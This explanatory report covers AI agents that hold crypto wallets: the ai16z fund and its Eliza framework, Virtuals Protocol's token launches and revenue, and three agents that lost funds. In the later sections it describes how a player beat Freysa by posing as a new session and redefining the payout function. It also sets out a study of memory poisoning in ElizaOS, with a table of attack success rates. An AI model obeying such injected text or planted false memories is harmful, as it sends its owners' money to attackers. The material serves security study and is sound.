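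People proposed and argued over the largest decisions about the fund in January 2025. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 25 January records a plan by Walters to put $15–30 million of the fund's assets into liquidity pools. The pools would offer tokens that other projects had donated, and buyers would pay for them in ai16z. This would create demand for ai16z, but the fund would gradually exchange other projects' tokens for its own, which would be worth little if the fund failed. A few days later the treasury sold some of the donated tokens, and members objected. According to the 31 January briefing, Walters then cancelled a proposal to sell more. He also put the project's development costs at $3–4 million a year.

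Elijah had kept 5% of the ai16z tokens and donated another 11% to the project's multi-signature wallet to pay developers. At a market capitalisation of $50 million, the donation was worth $5.5 million on paper, several times the fund's assets. The first-week notes list the wallet's address but not the people who could sign for it. The fund's main assets were in a daos.fun account that, according to the promotional page, combined control by the fund's creator with votes by its members. The project also told buyers that only a vote could create new tokens, although daos.fun was still building the voting page in the first week. None of these documents describes a key that only AI Marc could use. Walters hoped to move the agent into a trusted execution environment, which might have provided such a key.

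### Eliza, step by step

Eliza, a framework for building agents, had more lasting influence than the fund. A framework is ready-made code for the loop that connects a model to its tools. Walters told the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, in an interview that ChainCatcher published, that Eliza was his fifth. The paper *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's parts. Someone on the chat service Discord might, for example, ask an Eliza agent to swap 1 SOL for a certain token.

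1. The developer has already written a character file. It sets out the agent's backstory, personality and style, the services it can use and the company whose model it calls.
2. The central program receives the message and searches the agent's memory, a database of earlier conversations and facts. It looks for entries with a similar meaning, so they don't need to share any words with the new message.
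3. Components called providers add current information, such as the time, market prices and the wallet's balance. One of the built-in providers calculates how bored the agent should be with the conversation.
4. The program sends all this text to the model provider, for example OpenAI or Anthropic. The model's output contains a reply and may name an action.
5. If it names a swap, the code for that action checks the request, and a wallet plug-in signs and sends the transaction.
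6. Other components, called evaluators, pick out new facts and progress towards goals and store them in memory for the next turn.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) notes that the private key stays outside the model's input, but shows that false entries in an agent's memory can still misdirect its payments.

Before such frameworks, a developer who wanted an agent with a wallet had to connect a model, a social network and a blockchain by hand. With Eliza, the developer could do much of that work by changing settings. They could add a plug-in for another blockchain, and one line of code could be enough to register a new action or switch to a cheaper model. Walters's team wrote Eliza in TypeScript, a language that many web and blockchain developers already knew, and released it for free. Developers still had to pay for a server and for the model's output.

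By mid-January 2025, OAK Research had counted more than 350 contributors and 3,100 forks. It treated each fork as a developer who had built an agent. But a fork is only a copy of the code, made with one click, so there may have been far fewer working agents.

Eliza was also unfinished. Gao and colleagues list "Roughness is better" among their design principles, because simple code left more time for new features. In January 2025, users asked how to stop their agents from posting the agents' private reasoning on X. Another user asked how to let only one person request blockchain transactions from an agent. Without such a limit, any stranger can try prompt injection on an agent that controls money.

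### Two Elizas, a new name and a quarrel with X

In November 2024 the project's community split over two tokens named after Eliza. Walters launched one a few days after someone else launched the other. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* reports that he argued the older token had got ahead of his plans, and that he offered its holders some of the new tokens. The later lawsuit alleged that the older token lost about 87% of its value, and that a wallet linked to one of ai16z's partners had sold just before Walters's announcement.

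The ai16z token peaked on 2 January 2025 and fell 39% in eight days. Andreessen Horowitz demanded a name change, and on 26 January Walters announced that the project would become ElizaOS. By March the token was down 92% from its peak.

Walters's company, Eliza Labs, then lost access to its accounts on X. According to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs Files Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's X*, Walters said that X had demanded access to the framework and details of how it worked before it would restore the accounts, then stopped replying while it gained users for its own AI product. Eliza Labs sued in August 2025. The dispute exposed a weakness in agents like these. They attracted money by attracting attention, and holding a private key does not stop the owner of a social network from closing an account at any time.

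By then the token's market capitalisation was about $100 million, according to The Defiant. In September the project announced that it would replace ai16z with a new token, elizaOS. Holders would get six new tokens for each old one (The Block, *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS*, 2025). According to an ElizaOS newsletter (2025), the token swap opened on 6 November, two weeks after the original fund had been due to expire.

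Holders received six new tokens for each old one, but the total supply rose tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Someone who had owned 11 million tokens, or 1% of the supply, had 66 million after the exchange, or 0.6%. The other four of every ten new tokens went to the project's treasury, according to Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration*. The lawsuit alleged that this 40% of the new supply went to insiders, including 15% for private investors and 10% for the team and contributors, and that the project had not disclosed the dilution beforehand. The six-for-one ratio had been public since September, but holders also needed to know the new total supply to work out how much their share would shrink.

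### The lawsuit and the end of the treasury

In April 2026 Burwick Law filed a proposed class action in New York against Walters, Eliza Labs and others. The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses with losses. It mainly alleged that the project had sold the fund as AI-run while people operated it by hand.

ElizaOS (2026) reported that one of its main developers considered the suit baseless and had code to prove that the team had built everything it promised. The code addresses only part of the complaint. Eliza existed and many people used it, but a working framework for agents does not prove that an agent managed this fund. The project's own records from January 2025 suggest that one did not.

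Walters announced a settlement on 4 August 2026, so no court decided the question. He said the project gave the holders "the rest of the treasury and all the money we had", and that the claim was ridiculous but the project could not afford to fight it. Castro (2026), in *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*, found no public record of the terms beyond Walters's account. Walters also said that he had once held $25 million in his wallet, had never cashed out and now owned none of the tokens. Castro points out that this doesn't settle the allegations of insider trading, which concerned other people's wallets. The foundation behind the token is closing, while Walters continues to develop Eliza without one.

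The new token reached $0.039 in November 2025, according to CoinMarketCap's *elizaOS price*. In early December 2026 it was trading at about $0.00026, with a market capitalisation of $2.3 million. A person who had bought $1,000 of ai16z at the January 2025 peak and exchanged it for the new token would have had about 62 cents' worth. The $2.3 million is mostly notional, because Solana Compass' *elizaOS (elizaOS) Coin Price* puts the token's available liquidity on Solana at $5,827, and the individual pools it lists add up to less than $14,000. On 1 December, $164,000 of trading moved the price between $0.00015 and $0.00051.

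## Virtuals Protocol, which launches agents with their own tokens

Virtuals Protocol gave each agent a token that people could trade, and took a fee on the trades. It was one of the two large agent platforms of the period, along with Eliza, which spread because its code was free. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a study of trading agents and the people who bought their tokens, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) count more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025. Customers paid these agents a tiny fraction of what people spent on the agents' tokens.

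Virtuals began in 2021 as PathDAO, a guild for players of blockchain games. Its founders, Jansen Teng and Weekee Tiew, run it from Kuala Lumpur and turned to AI agents in early 2024, according to OKX Ventures' *AI Agent Economic Infrastructure Research Report (Part 1)* (2026). It operates mainly on Base, a blockchain that the US exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

### From bonding curve to open market

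The platform has its own currency, VIRTUAL, with a fixed supply of one billion. Under the standard rules, agent tokens trade against VIRTUAL rather than dollars, so anyone buying an agent's token has to buy VIRTUAL first. Coin Bureau checked the launch rules against Virtuals' documentation on 7 October 2026 for its *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026).

1. The creator sets up the agent, which costs nothing, and then decides whether to give it a token. The token launch has usually cost 100 VIRTUAL, though Blockworks notes a period when it cost 10.
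2. The token starts on a bonding curve, where buyers pay in VIRTUAL.
3. Once the curve holds 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates". The platform's contracts move it to a liquidity pool on Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts, where anyone can trade it.
4. Whoever funds such a pool normally receives certificates that they can later exchange for its contents. Virtuals locks these certificates for ten years, so nobody can empty the pool and leave buyers with tokens they cannot sell.
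5. Every trade carries a 1% fee.

Accounts of who receives the fee differ because the rules have changed. Blockworks' *Virtuals* describes an early version in which fees from graduated tokens went to the agent's owner to pay for the agent's upkeep. *버추얼 프로토콜(VIRTUAL)* (2025), an information sheet from the Korean exchange Coinone, reports that by 12 May 2025 the platform's treasury took the whole fee before graduation. After graduation, 70% went to the creator and 30% to incentives for commerce between agents. In October 2026 the normal split was 70% to the creator and 30% to the treasury.

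In spring 2025 Virtuals introduced "Genesis" launches. According to DWF Labs, these replaced the curve with allocations based on points that people earned by taking part. "Unicorn" launches replaced Genesis that October (Miller, 2025, *Unicorn Launches New Tokenization Framework for AI Agents*). Creators can now also turn on a tax against snipers, which are bots that buy in the first seconds of a launch. The tax starts at 99% of the purchase and falls to 1% over up to 98 minutes.

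### One launch in numbers

Pear by Virtuals, the documentation of a project on the platform, gives two examples of a creator's first purchase. Spending 2,000 VIRTUAL buys 24.8% of the tokens and brings the market capitalisation to 10,600 VIRTUAL, while spending 42,000 VIRTUAL buys 87.4% and brings it to 377,000 VIRTUAL. All four results fit the x × y = k rule for liquidity pools if the curve deducts its 1% fee first and starts with one billion tokens and 6,000 VIRTUAL. Those 6,000 VIRTUAL exist only in the formula, to give the token a starting price.

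Take the smaller purchase. After the fee, 1,980 VIRTUAL reaches the curve, which brings the total in the formula to 7,980. The tokens left on the curve must fall to

6,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 7,980 ≈ 751.9 million

and the creator receives the other 248.1 million.

If other people spend 40,000 VIRTUAL, nobody sells before graduation, and everything left on the curve moves into the new pool, the pool opens with 41,580 VIRTUAL and 126.1 million tokens. The creator then sells, with one VIRTUAL at an assumed price of $1.50, the rate in Pear's documentation.

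| Moment | VIRTUAL paid in and still there | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone buys | 0 | $9,000 |
| After the creator's purchase | 1,980 | $15,900 |
| When the pool opens | 41,580 | $495,000 |
| After the creator sells everything | 14,011 | $56,200 |

The creator has spent 2,100 VIRTUAL ($3,150), including the launch fee, and gets back about 27,600 VIRTUAL ($41,400) before the trading fee. The other buyers paid a total of $60,000 and would receive about $13,200 if they all sold now.

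The ten-year lock would not have prevented any of this, because the creator sold tokens without using the pool's certificates. Coin Bureau also points out that a creator can abandon an agent while its token keeps trading. The lock keeps a market open for the token but does not require anyone to keep running the agent. One optional module, "60 Days", addresses this by letting a founder back out after a trial period, in which case buyers can get part of their money back.

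### Where the agents' money came from

In September 2024, before the launchpad opened, Virtuals Protocol's *Monthly Update* (2024) described a girl band of three AI-generated singers with more than 500,000 TikTok followers. About 700 viewers sent gifts during an average livestream. This income was closer to wages than the tokens strangers sent to Truth Terminal, because the viewers were paying for entertainment and more came back for the next show. But a company produced the show and ran the account.

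Creators' next source of income was trading fees. A creator receives 70% of a 1% fee, or $7 for every $1,000 traded. If an agent's server and model cost $1,000 a month, its token needs about $143,000 of trading every month to cover them. The fee is the same on sales and purchases, so creators earn money even when people are rushing to sell. The income dries up only when people lose interest, as most eventually did. In the 30 days to 7 October 2026, the whole platform generated $529,198 in fees, according to DefiLlama data cited by Coin Bureau. Virtuals kept $159,883. Even if creators had received all the rest, an equal split among 18,000 agents would have given each about $20.

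Payments for use were supposed to be the agents' most important source of income. Forkast describes a charge in VIRTUAL for each request to an agent's model, which goes into the agent's wallet. But in the platform's early months, the functions for earning revenue and holding it in an on-chain treasury were not yet active, and Four Pillars, a research firm, observed that most people used Virtuals simply as a launchpad. Some agents charged indirectly. For example, aixbt, which collected market news from more than 400 well-known cryptocurrency accounts, limited its trading terminal to people with over 600,000 of its tokens. Buying those tokens on the market raised their price, but the agent received only its share of the trading fee.

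Virtuals described token buyers as co-owners. Eren's Four Pillars article *Virtuals Fun* (2024) explained that they would receive an agent's earnings through the token. Two years later, Coin Bureau found that an agent token does not by itself give its holder shares, ownership of the software or any claim on revenue. DefiLlama recorded no revenue for token holders in the 30 days to 7 October 2026.

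### Abilities that depended on the token's price

In the first version of the launchpad, an agent gained abilities as its token's market capitalisation rose. According to Eren, these included posting on X by itself and having its own wallet. According to Pear's documentation, which uses the platform's terms, a "prototype" agent became "sentient" when its curve reached 42,000 VIRTUAL. The label depended only on how much people had paid for the token, so the model could be exactly the same before and after the change.

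Early buyers therefore had to speculate without evidence about the agent, which could not post or pay for anything until enough of them had bought its token. They had an interest in unlocking it however good it was, because once it could post, it could promote the token they held. The agent also received its wallet without passing any test, when its token had just become valuable, even though strangers could easily manipulate it. A cautious operator tests software before letting it spend money, and starts with small amounts.

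The rule has since gone. By October 2026 an agent could hold funds and take paid jobs without issuing a token at all.

A person or company can also spend from a Virtuals agent's "own wallet." Yu and colleagues explain that Virtuals creates each agent as an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token, using an Ethereum standard called ERC-6551. The standard attaches a smart-contract account to the NFT and lets whoever owns the NFT direct the account. The platform's newer tools keep signing keys on the developer's computer or with a managed wallet service.

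### Luna

Luna, a member of the TikTok band, was the platform's showpiece. Her X account published its first post, "hello kittens", on 15 October 2024, and the LUNA token launched the next day, according to the cryptocurrency exchange Backpack. The account then began sending LUNA as tips to some of the users who put a Base address in their X profiles. Eren called this the first demonstration of an AI agent carrying out blockchain transactions autonomously.

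In GAME, Virtuals' framework for running agents, a language model serves as a high-level planner. It receives the agent's goal and personality and generates a task, such as rewarding active fans. It passes the task to one of several "workers", each with a fixed list of functions it can call, which might include reading profiles or sending tokens. In a system like this, people write the goal and personality, decide to include a function for sending tokens, and put tokens in the wallet. The model's output can then determine who gets a tip, what the accompanying post says, and perhaps the amount, if the function leaves it open.

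The ledger doesn't show whether Luna sent its tips autonomously. Yu and colleagues looked at four other agents with public addresses, including ai16z's and aixbt, and could not tell whether software had made the transactions or a person had signed them. The claim that Luna acted autonomously therefore rests largely on what Virtuals said about its own product.

The tips also cost little, because the account paid in LUNA. The token was valuable because people were talking about Luna, and strangers who received some had a reason to talk about her more. Luna's account was giving tokens away in the hope of publicity, as Truth Terminal's admirers had done when they sent tokens to Truth Terminal.

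In December 2024 Story Protocol, a blockchain project for licensing creative work, reportedly hired Luna as a social-media intern at $365,000 a year, or $1,000 a day. If Story paid, Luna earned income for a service, which Truth Terminal had not. But the annual rate doesn't show how many days Story paid for. Story was also partly buying publicity for hiring an AI, and a second company to hire one would get less of it.

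The LUNA token was worth well over $100 million at its peak that winter. Forkast later valued it at $5.3 million, when VIRTUAL was worth $427 million. LUNA was still among the more valuable agent tokens. GAME, the framework's own token, was worth $4.9 million, and the others Forkast lists were below $100,000.

### The market's rise and fall

In its first three weeks, in October and November 2024, the launchpad produced 1,000 agents, 17,000 token holders and $250 million of trading, according to Virtuals figures that Eren reports. On one day in January 2025, the protocol took in $1.02 million. By the end of February, it was earning about $35,000 a day, a drop of 97%, according to OKX Ventures. The October 2026 figures work out to roughly $5,300 a day.

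VIRTUAL followed the same course. It reached about $5 at the start of January 2025. *Virtuals Protocol Price Reaches $0.56 (VIRTUAL)* (Lincoln, 2026) gives a price of $0.56 on 16 August 2026, about 89% lower. Lincoln's market capitalisation of $560 million counts all one billion tokens, including any still in the treasury, which received 350 million at the start. VIRTUAL, which buyers needed in order to buy agent tokens, still held its value better than most of those tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* compared 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that VIRTUAL made up about 90% of their combined value, while most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

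It is harder to say how many of the agents still work. Virtuals reported more than 18,000 agents in February 2026, while LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* gives over 44,000 "projects" since October 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, since 26,000 launches in a few months would not fit with everything else known about the market. About 2,000 agents, roughly one in nine of the 18,000, have joined the platform's system for paid work, and some of those may since have stopped. Solana Compass reports that some tokens from the Solana launchpad Virtuals opened in early 2025 kept trading, while others had little trading soon after launch.

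The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most agents were basic connections to other services and that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". It said the successful agents had founders who knew how to trade.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined agents registered under ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent identities, and found that only 0.9% of the registrations were genuine, active agents, almost all of them on Base. It classed 49.5% as empty and 47% as templates that hardly anyone touched again. These percentages don't apply to Virtuals, because registering an agent under ERC-8004 is different from launching a token. But in both systems, a person can create an entry for an agent much faster than they can build an agent that does anything.

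Some tokens were worth thousands of times as much as the money their agents managed. Yu and colleagues compare the two for three investment agents on Virtuals:

| Agent | Peak market capitalisation | Peak funds managed | Ratio of the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 |
| Ribbita | $428,160 | $25,317 | 17 |

According to the study, the ratio of token value to assets exceeded 10,000 for both Vader AI and Axelrod. If the Vader AI figure is right, it must refer to a day other than the two peaks. The ratio for ai16z was much lower, at about 100. Axelrod had $2,244 in assets and a token worth $22.7 million, so doubling its assets would have made no noticeable difference to a token holder.

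### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues also measured what happened to buyers, but they used 11 projects on Solana rather than agents on Virtuals. Everyone on Virtuals needs VIRTUAL before buying an agent's token, so the researchers could not tell which agent a person's VIRTUAL was for. The Solana projects include ai16z, Truth Terminal's GOAT and Zerebro, another agent with its own token.

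The researchers inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's token balances. They counted an increase as a purchase and a decrease as a sale, both at that day's median price. To calculate profit or loss, they assumed that each wallet sold its oldest tokens first, then added the unrealized gain or loss on the remaining tokens.

By the end of February 2026, 925,323 wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. About 62% had lost money and 28% had made money. The top 1% of profitable wallets, 2,590 in all, made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. The most profitable wallet made $158.2 million on ai16z.

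One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million, or 87%, of the $191.7 million net loss, calculated by multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets. Aiccelerate had fewer than 10,000 holders, and one of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a transfer or a free distribution from a purchase. A founder who received free tokens near the peak and kept them would appear to have lost an enormous investment, so some of the largest recorded losses may be money that nobody spent.

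Total gains and total losses were each much larger than the net figure. If $1.81 billion was 81.4% of the gains, winners made about $2.2 billion in total and losers lost about $2.4 billion.

The results for ordinary buyers are more reliable. Two-thirds of ai16z holders lost money, and the median holder lost $3.93. The median loss for GOAT was one cent. Most people had evidently bet very little, while a minority lost a great deal. Holding SOL would have been safer. It fell 54% from its high during the study period, while the agent tokens fell 93% on average.

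The agents' own treasuries gained $34.3 million overall, mostly on paper, but this did little for people who bought the tokens. Aiccelerate's treasury made a profit while its token holders lost heavily. Truth Terminal's treasury showed a loss, but GOAT's holders were collectively up $24.1 million. Buyers' results depended mainly on when they bought and sold the token, and very little on the agent's skill at investing.

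Prices on Virtuals rose and fell at about the same time, and its bonding curve favoured early buyers in the same way, so its buyers probably fared similarly. Their total losses are unknown.

### Agents that hire agents

As token trading shrank, Virtuals focused more on having agents do paid work. Its Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) is a set of smart contracts that let a person or an agent hire another agent. For example, someone might pay an agent $10 for a research report on a token.

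1. The client finds a provider in a registry and creates a job.
2. The provider proposes a price.
3. The client pays $10 into escrow, a contract that holds the money until the job is over.
4. The provider's agent produces the report.
5. The client, or a separate evaluator that may itself be an AI agent, accepts or rejects it.
6. The contract pays the provider if the report passes and refunds the client if it fails.

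Escrow solves a problem for software that makes irreversible payments to strangers. But the contract can check only whether the evaluator approved the report, not whether the report is good. If a careless evaluator approves a worthless report, the money can't be recovered.

OKX Ventures reports that $9 of a $10 payment goes to the agent's wallet and $1 to the treasury. Blockworks reports that the $9 is split into $6 for the agent's team and $3 for buying back the agent's token. Customers can pay for jobs in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, so they no longer need to hold VIRTUAL. The system also accepts payments through x402, a method for programs to pay over the web.

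The contracts run on a public blockchain, but other parts of the marketplace depend on ordinary companies. According to Google Cloud's customer case study *Virtuals Protocol*, Google's search service finds agents in the registry, and a Gemini model runs Butler, the assistant people use to place orders. Google could therefore disrupt much of the marketplace without access to any wallets.

### Agentic GDP and actual revenue

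Virtuals measures its success by "agentic GDP", or aGDP, which it presents as the total economic output of its agents. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, reported that aGDP was $479 million in March 2026. The agents' cumulative revenue was $1.16 million, or 0.24% of that.

Most of the difference comes from trades. Ethy AI, an agent that trades for its users, produced $218 million of aGDP, or 45.5% of the total, and OKX Ventures calculates that it kept 0.26% of the money it handled. If a user tells it to swap $1,000 of one token for another, aGDP can rise by $1,000 while the agent earns $2.60. Swapping the same $1,000 back and forth, for ten swaps in all, would add $10,000 to aGDP and $26 to revenue.

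Unlike aGDP, a country's GDP counts the broker's commission on a sale of shares but not the price of the shares, because the shares already existed. By that standard, the agents' output was at most their $1.16 million of fees, and less after subtracting what they paid for computing and for one another's services. The three largest agents, all of which execute trades, made up 84.9% of aGDP. Luna, which sold performances, kept nearly all of what customers paid, so the two measures are nearly equal for an agent like Luna.

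Virtuals aimed to reach more than $3 billion of aGDP a year in 2026. At March's ratio, the agents would earn about $7.3 million from that. The protocol itself had earned far more than the agents, with a total of $39.5 million by May from launches, trading and services, according to another article by BlockEden.xyz (2026).

Revenue has grown since, according to figures from the platform's own tracking site that Coin Bureau reports:

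| | March 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed jobs | 1.77 million | 2.28 million |
| Agents' cumulative revenue | $1.16 million | $4.08 million |
| Average revenue per job | $0.66 | $1.79 |

The extra 510,000 jobs brought in $2.92 million, or about $5.70 each, almost nine times the earlier average. Agents may have started selling more valuable services, but in February 2026 Virtuals also announced a programme that could pay qualifying agents up to $1 million a month. The agents' total revenue grew by little more than $400,000 a month, less than half the maximum reward.

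Rewards of that size can lead developers to buy from themselves. Suppose a developer owns two agents and has one hire the other for $100. Under the split that OKX Ventures describes, $90 comes back, so the developer loses $10. If the reward for the sale is more than $10, the developer profits without any outside customer, and the platform records a completed job and $100 of revenue. Nobody has shown how common this is. Coin Bureau could not determine what share of the activity was organic, and found no public data on how many customers come back or what the agents earn after costs.

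Ethy AI is the best evidence that an agent on the platform can cover its running costs. By October 2026 it had completed about 1.1 million jobs and taken in $572,800, or around 52 cents a job, which could plausibly pay for a server and some calls to a model. Its March figures imply nearly the same revenue, however, so little of the growth since then came from Ethy. By October, Axelrod had earned $28,100 and Otto AI, which sells market information, had earned $18,000. The $4.08 million averages about $2,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 agents that have joined ACP, over more than 18 months and before expenses. An agent's owner can withdraw whatever is left.

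## Freysa, aixbt and Lobstar Wilde, three agents that lost funds

Between November 2024 and February 2026, three agents that could make payments without a person's approval lost large sums. A player persuaded the model behind Freysa to release a prize. An intruder used the operators' controls to make aixbt send funds. Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about 53 million tokens after a crash erased its record of how many it owned.

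### A prize for talking an agent into paying

Freysa was a game, opened on 22 November 2024, in which an AI agent controlled a pool of ether and anyone could pay to send it a message. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any message, told it never to release the pool. The first player to get the money out could keep it. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison described the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive, and noted that anyone could inspect the system prompt and the source code.

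The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a limit of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). Seventy per cent of the fees went into the prize. By this rule the 100th message cost about $22, the 300th about $102 and the 482nd about $420. All 482 together cost

10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

and more than half of that came from the last hundred messages. The prize's share would be about $37,000. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, gives a starting pool of $3,000, so the rule predicts a prize of about $40,000. The actual prize was $47,316.05, or 13.19 ether according to Alea Research. Players paid in ether, so a rise in its price during the game would explain some of the gap.

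The 482nd attempt won the prize. By then 195 players had taken part. Some had posed as security auditors, and others had made philosophical or emotional appeals. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, wrote a message that imitated the start of a new session with fresh instructions. In it, the winner redefined the function for releasing the prize as one for accepting incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function, and the software paid out the whole pool.

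The winning player accepted the rule that the agent must protect the money, but gave a false account of which action would do so. The player described the function as a way to approve incoming payments, which need no approval on a blockchain. The model received both the developers' description of the function and the player's as text, and the function did the same thing however the player described it.

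Freysa refused 481 of 482 requests, but even a failure rate that low puts funds at risk over many attempts. If each attempt had a 1-in-482 chance of success, the prize pool would have had only a 37% chance of surviving all 482. The message fee slowed attackers down. The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, so it was worth sending only for someone who put its chance of success above about 1%. Agents that answer strangers on X usually lack this deterrent because they don't charge for messages.

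The developers then ran a second game with a maximum fee of $20, and a player won $12,920.08 using a method similar to the first winner's. In a third game, players had to get the model to output "I love you", and the system prompt was hidden at first. The winner received $20,843.04.

Freysa's operators had planned to give the prize away, so for them the payout was the end of a game. Most of the money came from customers, whereas Truth Terminal received gifts. According to answers that the developers relayed to The Block, 15% of the fees went back to players and another 15% went to later games. The fees were income for a service, but players paid them because they expected the agent to fail.

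### The intruder in aixbt's dashboard

The agent aixbt, which posted market commentary and had a token on Virtuals, lost about 55 ether on 18 March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the ether came from aixbt's "simulation wallet", which the agent used to build model portfolios but which held real ether.

0rxbt, the person who oversees the account, called the theft a "dashboard access hack". The dashboard was the operators' control panel for the agent. According to team statements quoted in Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, an intruder got into it and queued two malicious replies, which led the agent to send the ether. The Block found no detailed technical account of the break-in at the time. It is not publicly known whether the intruder used a stolen password, a software flaw or somebody's help.

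The Block also suggested that the attacker might have manipulated the agent through a series of social media posts, which would make the theft similar to Freysa's loss. The agent's posts also contradicted the team's account, but they are weak evidence because a language model has no information about who logged in to a dashboard unless somebody puts the access records into its input. The team's repairs fit its explanation better. It paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys, which are sensible steps after a break-in but would do little to prevent someone from manipulating the model with another public post. However, nearly all the evidence comes from the team.

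If the team is right, a model with better judgement would probably not have saved the money, because the intruder had the operator's own controls. An operator wants an agent to ignore payment requests from strangers but carry out those that arrive through these controls. A second login step, or a wallet that required separate approval for large payments, could have stopped the theft without any change to the model.

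Operators have to protect more than an agent's private keys, because someone who can rewrite the agent's instructions or queue its replies may be able to direct its money without a key. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* cites a demonstration in which attackers altered the instructions in agents' character files so that the agents promoted fraudulent tokens.

### Lobstar Wilde's 53 million tokens

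The operator of the third agent, Lobstar Wilde, said no attacker was involved in its loss. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with the OpenClaw framework. In February 2026 he gave it a Solana wallet holding $50,000, an X account and access to trading services. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the agent's stated goal was to become a millionaire. Pash advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

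Strangers soon launched a token named LOBSTAR. They sent the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for trading fees to go to its wallet. When people begged for money in its replies, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them and post a mocking comment. The posts attracted attention, which led to more trading and more fees.

Then a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR. Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traces the mistake to a crash earlier that day:

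1. The name of a tool in one of the agent's calls exceeded a limit of 200 characters. The company that supplied the model rejected every request containing that call, and the agent stopped for more than six hours.
2. OpenClaw normally shortens a long conversation by summarising it, and first prompts the model to save important facts to disk. The session crashed before this could happen.
3. Pash started a new session. The files that described the agent's personality and tools survived, but the working record of the old conversation did not. That was the only place where the agent's gift of 52 million tokens had been recorded.
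4. He told the agent to read its old message logs. From these the model could reconstruct the routine of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the contents of the wallet.
5. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. The model's output treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase, and the agent sent them.

SolanaFloor reports that the agent transferred about 53 million tokens, with a quoted value of $441,000. At that price, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent nearly 1,500 times as many as it should have. Wallet software could have caught the error by comparing the number of tokens in the payment with the number on the receipt for the purchase.

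The recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes, reportedly for around $40,000, or 9% of their quoted value. The formula for a liquidity pool gives that result if all the trading took place in one pool that held about $44,000. Pash's figure of $450,000 is therefore a poor measure of the loss, especially as the agent had received the tokens for free.

A seller who waited might have made more. As the story spread, about $42 million of LOBSTAR changed hands within 24 hours, and the same tokens later had a quoted value of almost $550,000, though that demand came largely from the mistake itself. Like Truth Terminal, the agent also became richer because people found it entertaining. Pash reports that its wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend, after collecting fees from the new trading.

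Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. A deliberate gift would look the same on the ledger as an accidental one, so the accident explanation depends on Pash's account of the software. His account is specific, and it is embarrassing because he acknowledges that he already knew the risks of a session reset and still missed this one.

### Planting false memories

Lobstar Wilde's software lost a fact about its wallet. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a Princeton-led study, examines the opposite problem, in which an attacker adds false information. The study used ElizaOS, the ai16z project's framework for agents.

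Researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a request for 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first on a test network where coins have no value and then with real ether, although the model never saw the private key.

The researchers then marked all text from outsiders as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This stopped the simple attack, but it failed if the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel, because the agent's memory then contained a similar request that had gone through.

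A more serious weakness was how ElizaOS stored memories. It kept conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database. On Discord, the researchers sent a message containing an invented conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a different user later made an ordinary transfer request on X, the agent retrieved the false history and sent test coins to the researchers' address instead.

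The researchers built a benchmark to measure how often such attacks work. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. They placed the malicious text either in data that the agent looked up during a task (prompt injection) or in a summary of its past actions (false memory). They tested four models with three system prompts. The default prompt had no special warnings about attacks, the second contained a warning about risky instructions, and the third instructed the model to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data.

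The table combines the results for all the tasks. The first two columns of results use the default prompt.

| Model | Prompt injections that succeeded | False memories that succeeded | False memories that succeeded when the model was told to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 95% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 78% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2% | 75% | 40% |

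Averaged over the three system prompts, false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models. The prompt with the security warning lowered Claude's rate to 51% but left GPT-4o-mini's at 92%. These figures assume the false memory is already in the model's input. A complete attack would succeed less often, because the attacker must first get the memory into the database and the agent must retrieve it at the right moment.

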